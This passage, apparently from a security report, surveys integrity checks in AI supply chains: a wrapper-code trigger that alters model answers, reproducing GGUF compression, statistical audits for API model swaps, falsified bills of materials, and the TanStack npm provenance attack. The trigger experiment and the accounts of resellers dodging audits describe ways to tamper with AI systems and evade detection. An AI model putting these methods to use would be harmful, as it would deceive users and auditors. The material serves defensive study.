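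*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) tested what an attacker can do with those other files alone. The researchers hid a marker in the wrapper code and put two hashes in a settings file beside it. After the model answers, the wrapper computes both hashes again and alters the answer only if they match. Someone who inspects only one of the files is less likely to notice the condition.

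The experiment covered 15 models. In the main test, which used five models, the altered text, a harmless banner, appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on five of the six tasks scored for it, so a team that only ran benchmarks would hardly notice the change. When a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper, the banner still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases. The signature probably did not cause the drop, because it never covered the changed files. According to the paper, the figures partly reflect how the test displayed and read the answers.

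Signing the whole folder stops the attack if the user checks who signed it, because any change to the wrapper or settings breaks the original maker's signature. This follows from how signatures work, so no experiment was needed.

Testing the wrapper with many models adds little evidence, because it edits the text after the model has finished and would do so with almost any model. The hidden condition also requires someone to supply a secret key on the machine where the wrapper runs, which a remote attacker usually cannot do. A wrapper that alters answers without a key is a more realistic threat, though it is easier to find by reading the code.

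### Compressed copies

People who run language models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy, often in the GGUF format and often made by a third party. The original maker's signature can't verify this copy, because it covers the original weights and compression changes the file's hash. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made the file, and a dishonest person could sign a copy that contains a backdoor.

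To check the compression, someone else has to repeat it and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and 198 had suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything their procedure requires. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for the compiler and processor that produced a file. For 148 of the 198, the weights and other inputs seemed to be available and only this information was missing.

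The two researchers then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four of these repositories, all from one publisher. Using only the model's description page, they reproduced one. When they also used the right compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, which they could read from the published file, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on another. They never found the settings for the remaining file, which came from an older release of llama.cpp, the program that does the compressing.

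The compiler matters because it can determine whether a program multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once, or rounds after each step. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale that llama.cpp chooses for a block of weights, and so the bytes it stores. Two honest people can therefore get different hashes, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. One compiler setting removed this difference for the formats in the main comparison, with no measurable loss of quality.

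Allowing small differences would weaken the check. Liu and Tsai estimate that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from differences that arise without tampering, and their statistical test missed a targeted change entirely. An exact match is better evidence, but it requires the publisher to provide the calibration file, a set of measurements that guides the compression. When they recomputed this file from the same text, it came out slightly different, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers. Even an exact match would not reveal that someone had designed the original weights to misbehave after honest compression.

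### Models behind an API

Users who reach a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to someone else's computer, don't receive the model file, so they can't hash it. A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model. Users see only text, and the same model can give different answers to the same question, so they need statistical tests to detect a swap.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model and compare them position by position. Let S(P,Q) be the average number of positions at which an answer from P and an answer from Q to the same prompt agree. The distance between the trusted copy P and the API Q is then

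S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2 × S(P,Q).

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers agree as often between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes the researchers tried, such as compression or hidden watermarks, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught only about three quarters.

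In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. A flag means the answers differ from those of Meta's published weights, which can result from compression or unusual settings as well as a swap. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. Their paper discloses this connection and says the company had no part in the work.

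Unofficial resellers are harder to trust. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 mismatches.

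Saving money would not explain all the mismatches. In four cases, the match was a cheap model from another company, such as a small GLM model in place of GPT-5. In three, it was an older or less capable DeepSeek model. In the other four, it was a newer or larger model from the same company, which a reseller would be unlikely to substitute to cut costs. Those four may be due to tool errors or careless routing.

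A reseller's model can pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of three resellers. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three.

### When only some answers come from another model

A provider can make detection harder by swapping the model for only a fraction of requests, or by using the advertised model when a request looks like a benchmark. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses both tactics. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one API answer for each of 100 prompts, plus 100 answers per prompt from a local copy of the model. The paper also evaluates the test on partial swaps. A newer test needs no local answers to the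 audit prompts.

In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues run the advertised model locally and measure how surprising it finds each answer from the API. For each word or part of a word, they take the surprise s (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it), subtract the average surprise H that the model would expect at that point, and add up the differences. Dividing by the expected spread gives a score for the whole answer:

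z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where σ² is the expected variance of the surprise. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the scores of all answers together. The test therefore first adjusts the model's temperature, a setting for randomness, until the scores average about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, it raises an alarm.

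An audit takes 200 requests, costs at most 16 cents in API fees and needs two to eight minutes on a GPU. The table shows how often the audit detected a provider that sold Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with another model.

| Model behind 10% of the answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
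| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The hardest substitute to detect is the previous release of the same model, and in one case the test failed completely. When Mei and colleagues adapted the two earlier tests and calibrated them for the same range of honest settings, neither detected a 10% swap in short answers with 200 requests. All these audits were simulations that mixed real answers from the substitute with answers from a local copy of the advertised model.

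On 26 ordinary honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. But a service that openly added its own instructions to every request set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to question the provider before accusing it of fraud. The test also requires the model's weights, so it cannot check a reseller of closed models such as GPT-5. For those models, the auditor has to compare the reseller's answers with those from the maker's own API.

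*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a reseller could recognise test questions and send them to the real model. It combines the results of many questions so that a few revealing ones can still indicate a substitution. API-TAIL uses ordinary user requests, which should be harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues add that a service may change its model after passing an audit, so audits would have to continue for as long as anyone uses the service.

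A checker can be more certain if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and checker share a random seed, the starting value for the model's random choices, so the checker can compare individual choices with those the advertised model should have made. A reseller who is secretly swapping models has little reason to share the seed.

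## How can a bill of materials be false?

A matching hash and a valid signature show that a team has the file its maker approved, but not what the maker put into it. The team needs a bill of materials to know that, and this list can be false in several ways. The program that writes it may miss components. Someone may also tamper with the project beforehand so that the program writes a false list, or change a correct list afterwards.

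### From an entry to a warning

Programs called generators write most bills of materials, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. A shortened CycloneDX entry for Poco, a C++ library, could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "poco",
  "version": "1.9.0",
  "purl": "pkg:conan/poco@1.9.0"
}
```

The last line is a package URL, which combines the package system (here Conan), the name and the version in one identifier. An entry can also include a hash of the component, but many generators leave it out.

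A scanner looks up each entry's name and version in a database of known flaws. Suppose the database lists a flaw in every version of Poco before 1.13. The scanner raises a warning for an entry that lists version 1.9.0, because programs compare version numbers part by part and 9 is less than 13. The scanner doesn't examine the library itself, so if the entry gave the version as 1.13, the scanner would report nothing, even though the product still contained the vulnerable code.

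### Components that generators miss

Many generators read the project's own records of its dependencies, especially its lock file, rather than the finished software. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lock file for each project and measured what share of its packages each generator listed.

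| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because Syft and Trivy often exclude development dependencies, which programmers use to build and test software but do not ship. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. Such a list is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what runs on their machines, but it is a poor guide to the risks for the company that makes the product, because attackers also target development tools such as Nx.

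Neither Syft nor Trivy treats development packages consistently. Syft leaves them out in projects that use npm but lists them in the Yarn and pnpm projects that Prado and colleagues describe. Trivy sometimes drops a development package but keeps one of its dependencies. A customer can't easily tell which rule produced a given list.

Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty list. For Rust projects without one, cdxgen listed only 3.2% of the packages, and it gave the range of versions the project would accept instead of the version installed. AI projects may be especially exposed to this problem, since many language model repositories have no dependency file.

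A component can also appear under the wrong name. One JavaScript project used a third party's modified version of the package react-dom but referred to it by the original name. Cdxgen and Trivy listed it under the original name, while Syft used the modified package's own name. Anyone who checked the Cdxgen or Trivy list for a flaw in the modified package could have missed it.

Some studies report much better results than others because they check the generators against different reference data. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found the lists from Syft and Trivy fully accurate, but it compared them with the same lock files that the generators had read, so the result shows that the generators copy lock files correctly. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) used a reference collection of real repositories, including some with unusual layouts,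 and no generator found more than 58.5% of the dependencies. A longer list can also be less accurate. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's generator listed more components than Microsoft's for Python and Java, but Microsoft's found more of the real ones and made fewer false entries.

### Lists that are false from the start

An attacker can falsify a bill of materials by changing the project records that the generator copies. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (Özkan, Zou and Singelée, 2024) studies this attack in eight programming languages. The paper assumes that the attacker is a dishonest developer, or an outsider who controls a developer's computer, and wants the product to keep an old library with a known flaw without customers noticing. The attacker changes the library's version number in the project's records but leaves the library as it is. When a colleague later runs the generator, it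 copies the false number into the bill of materials.

In the researchers' example, Syft first listed the vulnerable version of the Poco library, 1.9. After the researchers changed the project's records but not the library, Syft listed version 1.13.

The attack worked for six of the eight languages: Python, C, C++, C#, JavaScript and PHP. The paper's summary table marks Python as resistant, but the text describes the attack on Python as successful, and the total of six is right only if Python is included. The Python result matters most for AI systems because so much of their software is written in Python.

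Java projects that use the build tool Maven and Rust projects that use Cargo resisted attempts to hide a flawed package by recording a safe version. Both tools download whatever version the project's records name, so the false entry causes the safe version to be installed, which removes the flaw. This protection covers only packages that Maven or Cargo installs, not library code that a developer copies straight into the project.

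Signing the list does not help here, because the company signs the false list in good faith. Özkan and colleagues also considered in-toto, a system that checks whether each step of development followed agreed rules. Those rules have to let developers edit dependency records for ordinary updates, and the attacker makes the same kind of edit.

### Changes to a finished list

A signature can protect a correct list from later changes, but only if the recipient's software checks the signature. The KU Leuven researchers examined four programs that read bills of materials and report known flaws: Dependency-Track, Grype, cve-bin-tool and Bomber. None checked component hashes, and none required a signature, so an attacker who could alter a stored list could also delete its signature. One of the programs reported the wrong flaws when the researchers gave it a finished list whose version numbers they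 had changed.

Tampering with the project's records made the C# generator produce different hashes. The JavaScript generator stopped writing hashes for every component after a single version number had changed. Someone who checked the hashes might have become suspicious, but the four programs ignored them.

Tests by Prado and colleagues suggest that generators had changed little by September 2026. Syft still recorded no hashes for JavaScript or Rust packages, and neither did Trivy. Cdxgen, which was not in the KU Leuven study, recorded them for about 98% of packages. Syft and Trivy still depended on lock files, so false records would probably still mislead them, though Prado and colleagues did not test this. No published study seems to have retested the four programs that read the lists.

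### Comparing components with a registry

Özkan and colleagues propose checking each component against the registry that distributes it. PyPI, for example, publishes a hash for every file it offers. Their program computes the hash of the package file the project uses and compares it with the published hash for the version listed in the bill of materials. If the project contained an old version of a package and the bill of materials listed a newer one, the hashes would differ.

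The researchers built a working version for Python. They had to write their own generator because the standard one for Python recorded no hashes. They also had to keep the original package files, because pip normally discards each file after unpacking it, and the unpacked contents no longer match the published hash. The company must build its product from those stored files. Otherwise an insider could keep a genuine copy of the safe version in storage while the product used the vulnerable one.

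This comparison would expose the false version number in the Poco example, but it can't find a component that is missing from the list, because there is nothing to look up. It also can't check a company's private packages, which have no published hash. A malicious release on the registry, such as LiteLLM 1.82.8, would pass. The paper demonstrates that the method works but does not measure how often it would catch a false list or raise a false alarm.

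Özkan and colleagues outline a shared blockchain record of hashes for libraries that are not in any public registry. They did not build it, but they estimate that checking 1,000 dependencies would take about two seconds. Whoever registers a library first would own its entry, so an outsider could claim a library before its author did.

### Different lists for different customers

A dishonest vendor could also send one customer an accurate list and another customer a list that leaves out an embarrassing component. Customers would find this hard to notice because vendors often keep parts of their lists confidential anyway. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) describes Petra, a system that lets a vendor hide parts of a list while customers can still check that they all received the same one.

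Petra arranges the list as a tree, with the product at the top, its components below, and the details of each component at the bottom. It hashes each detail together with a random number, then combines the results. For a component with only a name and a version, the calculation is roughly

component hash = H(H(name, r₁), H(version, r₂))

where H is the hash function and r₁ and r₂ are the random numbers. Without them, a customer could guess hidden details. SPDX recognises 677 software licences, for example, so a customer could hash all 677 and see which one matched. Petra combines the component hashes in the same way into a Merkle tree, like the one Sentry builds for weights. The single hash at the top, the root, represents the whole list.

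Petra then encrypts the confidential details, gives each customer keys to the parts they may read, and computes a second set of hashes over the encrypted list. The vendor and whoever generated the list both sign it. If two customers with the same product have different root hashes, they have received different lists, but someone has to compare the hashes to find out. Vendors can publish the root hash in a public log, though Petra does not require it.

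Abu Ishgair and colleagues tested Petra on 3,380 lists with an average of 242 packages. Petra added less than a second for a list of average size and increased storage by about 13% on average. Nobody had yet used it in production.

Neither Petra nor the comparison with a registry detects a component that the vendor leaves out for every customer, because the roots all match when everyone receives the same false list. Abu Ishgair and colleagues explicitly exclude lists designed to conceal a malicious component. A customer who had no key to a detail may also not notice that it is missing, because the omission looks the same as stricter secrecy.

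### What an AIBOM adds

Both standard formats can describe a model and the software that runs it. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX lists the model as a component and attaches a model card, which can describe the model's datasets, test results and known limitations.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what an AIBOM should contain at minimum. Its seven groups of entries cover the AIBOM document, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for a model include its producer, version, licence, training, limitations and hash, and the models it derives from.

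A recipient can check some of these entries, but for others there is only the producer's word.

| Entry | What a recipient can do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Compute it from the downloaded file |
| File formats and number of files | Inspect the files |
| Benchmark scores | Repeat the test, if the producer gives the settings |
| Original model | Compare the weights, which gives some evidence but seldom proof |
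| Training data | Usually take the producer's word |
| Energy used in training | Take the producer's word |

A matching hash shows which model an AIBOM describes, but not whether the other entries are true. A producer can put the correct hash beside an invented list of training data. Checking that list would require evidence from the training run itself, such as an AIBOM that the training system generated and signed during the run.

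Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory first designed a detailed AIBOM form with ten categories, described in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*. Many answers rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to do for many models. When the researchers tried it on Meta's Llama 3.3 models, the information needed for many questions was unpublished or unverified.

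The AIRS framework tests a model and records the results as evidence. In a trial on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, it blocked a file in an unsafe format and detected a weight file that had been deliberately altered by one byte. A third test looked for signs that a model had already seen certain texts during training. It recognised half of the texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a control run that was close to chance overall still scored 27% on this measure, where guessing would give about 5%. The test used only 30 examples, so its results are weak evidence.

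Nathanson and colleagues also compared 26 of the AIRS fields with the two standard formats. SPDX 3.0 had counterparts for nine of them and CycloneDX 1.6 for seven. Both can record a model's name, identifier, version and licence. By their count, SPDX also covers the original model and evaluation results, while CycloneDX covers file hashes and inventories. They found no counterpart in either format for the compression method, adapters or the results of backdoor tests.

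The paper concludes that SPDX fits AI models much better than CycloneDX does, but nine against seven is a small difference. The paper may also underrate CycloneDX. It found no CycloneDX counterpart to evaluation metrics, but the generator in the next study writes CycloneDX files and has a field for those metrics.

### How complete AIBOMs are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest measurement. They generated an AIBOM for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The tool collects what it can from the model's repository and scores the result out of 100. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

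| Information in the AIBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every AIBOM had text in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were useful. The rest were placeholder text, which still earned points.

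The zero for intended use probably reflects the generator more than the models, since it is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 popular models came with a statement of what it was for. Seven of the model-card fields that Erfan and colleagues counted were empty in every AIBOM, which suggests that the generator either does not look for this information or does not recognise it. The scores therefore depend on both the repositories and the generator.

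The scores also do not measure whether the entries are true. A producer who named a false dataset would score higher than one who named none. None of the fields in the study is a hash of the weights, so even a high score does not show whether a recipient can match the AIBOM to the downloaded file. A large share of the 269 models with the top score were compressed GGUF copies, whose origin is particularly hard to verify. There seems to be no comparable study that checks AIBOM contents against the facts.

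### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duty to provide a bill of materials is in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, but it does not yet apply. From December 2027, makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU must include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies. A product could therefore meet this minimum without listing LiteLLM if LiteLLM came in through another package, as it did at FutureSearch.

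The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for some AI systems, but the text adopted in 2024 does not require a bill of materials by name. The G7 list is voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the list could help companies meet some of their duties under the Act.

In the United States, a 2021 executive order promoted bills of materials for software that the federal government buys. The White House budget office's 2022 guidance under the order let each agency decide whether to ask for one, so Özkan and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as a requirement for all such software. A supplier has to check its contract to see whether it must provide one.

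The American cyber-security agency CISA and its foreign partners updated their recommendations in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds, among other things, a hash for each component and a signature by the list's author. It also recommends that authors mark unknown information as unknown, which would help readers tell a gap in the list from a component that does not exist. But the document creates no new requirements, and common tools do not yet provide everything it recommends. In tests by Prado and colleagues, none of the three generators named the producer of any component.

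None of these rules seems to require anyone to compare a bill of materials with the finished software before a sale. The hashes that CISA now recommends would make such a comparison easier. A buyer who wants one still has to require it in the contract or do it themselves.

### Why an imperfect list is still useful

When a malicious release is disclosed, a large company first has to find out which of its systems contain it. It may have to ask every team unless it has bills of materials, which let it search all its products at once for releases such as LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. It can then start replacing credentials wherever it finds a match. Attackers may try stolen logins within hours, as they did in October, so even an afternoon's delay could matter.

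Practitioners seem to value the lists for this kind of search. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. In one, 17 experts rated the usefulness of bills of materials against supply-chain attacks at an average of 4.2 out of 5. In another, only 31 of 138 practitioners used lists they had received from others, but 20 of the 31 did so every week, and about four fifths used them to track vulnerabilities. These are opinions and habits, so a comparison of how fast companies respond with and without the lists would be better evidence.

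In an emergency, honest errors are a more likely obstacle than deliberate falsification. An insider who hides an old version of Poco has no reason to falsify the entry for LiteLLM, so a search for LiteLLM will still work. But many LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. If a generator ran the day before the attack, its list would show an older, harmless version, while a machine that installed the software the next morning could have the malicious one. A list made from the finished container image avoids this error if the company makes a new list for every image.

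A match on the list is therefore a good reason to act at once, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the component is not in use. If a generator finds only 58% of a project's dependencies, a search of its list could miss more than 40% of the places where a component is in use. The company still has to search its machines, and it can start with those that hold the most valuable credentials.

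## What does signed build provenance prove?

A bill of materials lists what a package contains, while build provenance records where and how a pipeline made it. Provenance with a valid signature is good evidence that a specific build service produced this exact file from a specific repository. It does not show that the code is harmless or that the maintainers meant to release it. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions with valid provenance, and every entry in it was accurate.

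### How a pipeline signs what it builds

Npm's Trusted Publishing lets a build pipeline publish packages without a stored password. The maintainer first tells npm which repository and workflow (a file of automated steps) may publish the package. When a workflow runs on GitHub, GitHub can issue it a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the branch (the line of development the code comes from). Npm compares the token with the maintainer's setting and, if they match, issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. This resembles the PyPI scheme that LiteLLM adopted after its first attack.

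The pipeline also uses its identity to sign the provenance through Sigstore. As with models, a signing program creates a new key pair, obtains a short-lived certificate for the public key, signs the provenance and discards the private key. Here, though, the certificate names the workflow instead of a person's login. An attacker who controls the workflow while it runs can therefore both publish and sign. According to GitHub (2025), npm attaches provenance to every package published this way unless the maintainer opts out.

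The provenance uses a format from in-toto, an open-source project for recording how people make software. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it, such as a test result or a description of a build. SLSA defines what a description of a build should contain. For a release of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for web applications, the main entries are:

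| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| File | The package's name and hash |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Repository | TanStack/router |
| Workflow | release.yml, on the main branch |

In-toto also lets a project specify the steps every release must go through and who may carry out each one. A checker can then compare the signed statements with that plan. By contrast, npm's provenance covers only the build.

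### What each SLSA level demands of an attacker

SLSA grades build systems by how hard it is to obtain false or misleading provenance from them.

| Level | What the build system must do | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produce provenance, which may be unsigned | Write a false statement |
| 2 | Run on a hosted service that signs the provenance | Get hostile code into the real pipeline |
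| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep signing keys out of their reach | Get hostile code into the source, its dependencies or the build instructions, or break the build service itself |

Level 2 already helps against dependency confusion, because an outsider cannot produce provenance showing that a package was built from the company's repository. As with signed models, the victim's software must still check the provenance against the expected source, or it will accept a package that the outsider built and signed elsewhere.

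### How isolation failed at TanStack

According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker prepared a malicious copy of TanStack's public repository on 10 May 2026 and proposed it as a change to the original the next day. A TanStack workflow that automatically processed such proposals ran the attacker's code with the repository's own permissions before anyone had reviewed it.

That code altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves time on later runs. GitHub let TanStack's release workflow use the same cache. When the workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, and the hostile code in them obtained the workflow's identity token and used it to publish. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) confirms that the attacker stole no npm tokens. The attacker also did not have to get a change accepted into the main branch.

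The release workflow was supposed to publish only if its tests passed. According to the security company Strobes, the malware broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware had already uploaded its packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that all 84 versions appeared within six minutes. The most popular of the 42 packages, react-router, had about 12.7 million downloads a week.

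An outside researcher noticed the attack within 26 minutes. Within the hour, TanStack marked the versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not stop them from installing them. Npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing versions that other packages depended on, so the files remained available for hours, until npm removed them that evening. TanStack admitted in its postmortem, as quoted by the technology news site devtake: "No internal alerting. We learned about the compromise from a third party."

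### Mistral AI, Guardrails AI and OpenAI

The malware was a worm. By 12 May, researchers had counted 373 malicious versions of at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI (NewMaxx, 2026, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*). The affected packages included Mistral AI's libraries for calling its models, on both registries, and Guardrails AI's PyPI package, which checks the inputs and outputs of language models. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket suspected TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack on LiteLLM.

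The worm also reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI says the malware got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could use and took a limited amount of credential material. The repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the attack created the same risk of fake apps as the Axios attack.

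OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates and no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data or production systems. It replaced the certificates anyway and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It delayed revoking the old certificate because that might have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. Instead, it worked with platform providers to block Apple from approving, or "notarizing", any more software signed with that certificate. A Mac would have refused to open a fake app without this approval unless the user overrode the warning.

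After the Axios attack in March, OpenAI had begun to set a minimum age for new packages and to introduce software that checks their provenance. The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum age is more likely to have worked than the provenance check. Npm removed the malicious TanStack versions on the day they appeared, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out, but a provenance check would have found nothing wrong with them.

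Other companies had more visible losses. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment. In September the security company CrowdSec disclosed that someone had used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that the token gave access through a former employee's account.

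### Would Level 3 have stopped the attack?

Several reports said the malicious packages carried valid attestations at SLSA Level 3, the strictest build level, which would mean that level had failed. The SLSA project replies that npm's provenance meets only Level 2, and that a Level 3 build service would have blocked the attack's main route.

The reply is right about the level, because Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and GitHub's shared cache allowed this. The mistake in the reports is easy to make because a valid signature does not show how well the build service isolates its builds. The provenance names the builder, but users have to find out separately which level that builder meets.

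The claim that Level 3 would have blocked the main route is also correct, but almost by definition, because that route needed a shared cache and Level 3 isolation removes it. How easily a project can get this isolation matters more in practice. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared release workflow instead of writing their own. The SLSA project concedes that this moves trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. One well-guarded workflow is probably easier to protect than thousands of homemade ones, but a break-in there could affect every project that calls it. The same attack might also still work if the shared workflow loads files from a cache that outsiders can change.

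Level 3 would not have corrected TanStack's first mistake, running a stranger's code with the repository's permissions, because SLSA has no requirement that a workflow's permissions be sensible. Even with perfectly isolated builds, that code might have stolen other credentials.

GitHub has since changed some of the settings that made the attack possible. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) lists changes including safer defaults for fetching code and a read-only cache. A workflow that can only read the cache cannot leave altered files there for the next one. TanStack removed the risky trigger from its workflows, pinned their third-party steps to exact hashes, and added automatic scans of the workflows.

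### A true statement that nobody checked

Level 3 would probably not have helped in the attack on the software company Red Hat three weeks later. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* that on 1 June, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages under the company's official npm name. They had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm accepted any workflow with the right filename, whatever branch it was on, so the attackers did not have to change the protected main branch. An isolated build service would have run their workflow and signed the result.

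The provenance of the Red Hat packages correctly recorded the temporary branches, so a user who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the packages. The same rule would not have stopped the TanStack packages, because TanStack's real release workflow had run on the main branch.

SLSA's newer Source Track could make such rules stricter. It provides signed evidence about how a change entered the repository, such as whether the project required a review and who took part. Red Hat's temporary branches would presumably have failed a rule requiring review. TanStack's release would still have passed, because the hostile code came from the cache and never entered the main branch.

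Checking all this evidence for every dependency takes a lot of work, so SLSA allows a trusted verifier to check it once and publish a signed summary that other users can rely on. Those users then depend on the verifier being honest and secure.

Attackers continued to publish malicious packages with valid provenance after these two cases. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package, published in August with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another such package in September.

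### Failed runs as an alarm

Both workflow runs that published the malicious TanStack packages ended with the status "failure". A failed run should not normally release anything, so a package from one is good reason for an alarm. Standard tools for checking SLSA provenance do not look at this status, and the provenance does not include it. To catch such a release, the build service or the maintainer has to compare the registry's new releases with the record of runs.

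The SLSA project estimates that an alarm could have shortened the attack by hours. That seems too optimistic for an alarm that only notifies the maintainers, because they learned of the attack within half an hour without one. Most of the delay came afterwards, while TanStack waited for npm to remove the files. An alarm could have shortened the attack by hours only if it had also blocked the packages automatically.

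The alarm would also have depended on the attacker's mistake. If the malware had not broken the tests, the run might have finished successfully. A broader alarm could work without a failed run by comparing every new version with the maintainers' planned releases.

Npm has added staged publishing, which holds a package uploaded by the pipeline until a maintainer approves it. Since September 2026, maintainers can approve a staged package only after npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). If TanStack had required this approval, the stolen identity alone would not have been enough to release the packages. A hurried maintainer might still approve a malicious version that the scanner had missed.

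### Independent rebuilders

A rebuilder is an independent party that builds a package again from the public source on its own machines. Users can install the rebuilder's version or compare it with the original. A rebuilder would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache, so its build from the main branch would have lacked the malware and differed from the published package.

The comparison works only if uncompromised builds produce identical files. A package may include the time of the build or depend on the exact version of a tool, so two uncompromised builds can differ, as the compressed models in the GGUF study did. Users who install the rebuilder's version avoid this problem but must trust the rebuilder.

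A rebuilder also has to choose the right source. One that followed the provenance of the Red Hat packages would have built from the attackers' branches, and the result might have matched the malicious packages. A build from the main branch would have exposed them. No rebuilder can detect malware that the maintainers have accepted into the main branch, and a dependency that is already malicious may end up in both the published package and the rebuild.

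The table compares these defences against three ways of publishing a malicious package, assuming that users enforce each rule and that honest rebuilds match.

| Defence | Attack like TanStack's | Attack like Red Hat's | Upload from outside with a stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require valid provenance from the expected repository | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Also require the main branch | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
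| Also require an isolated builder | Blocked | Blocked by the branch rule | Blocked |
| Compare with a rebuild of the main branch | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

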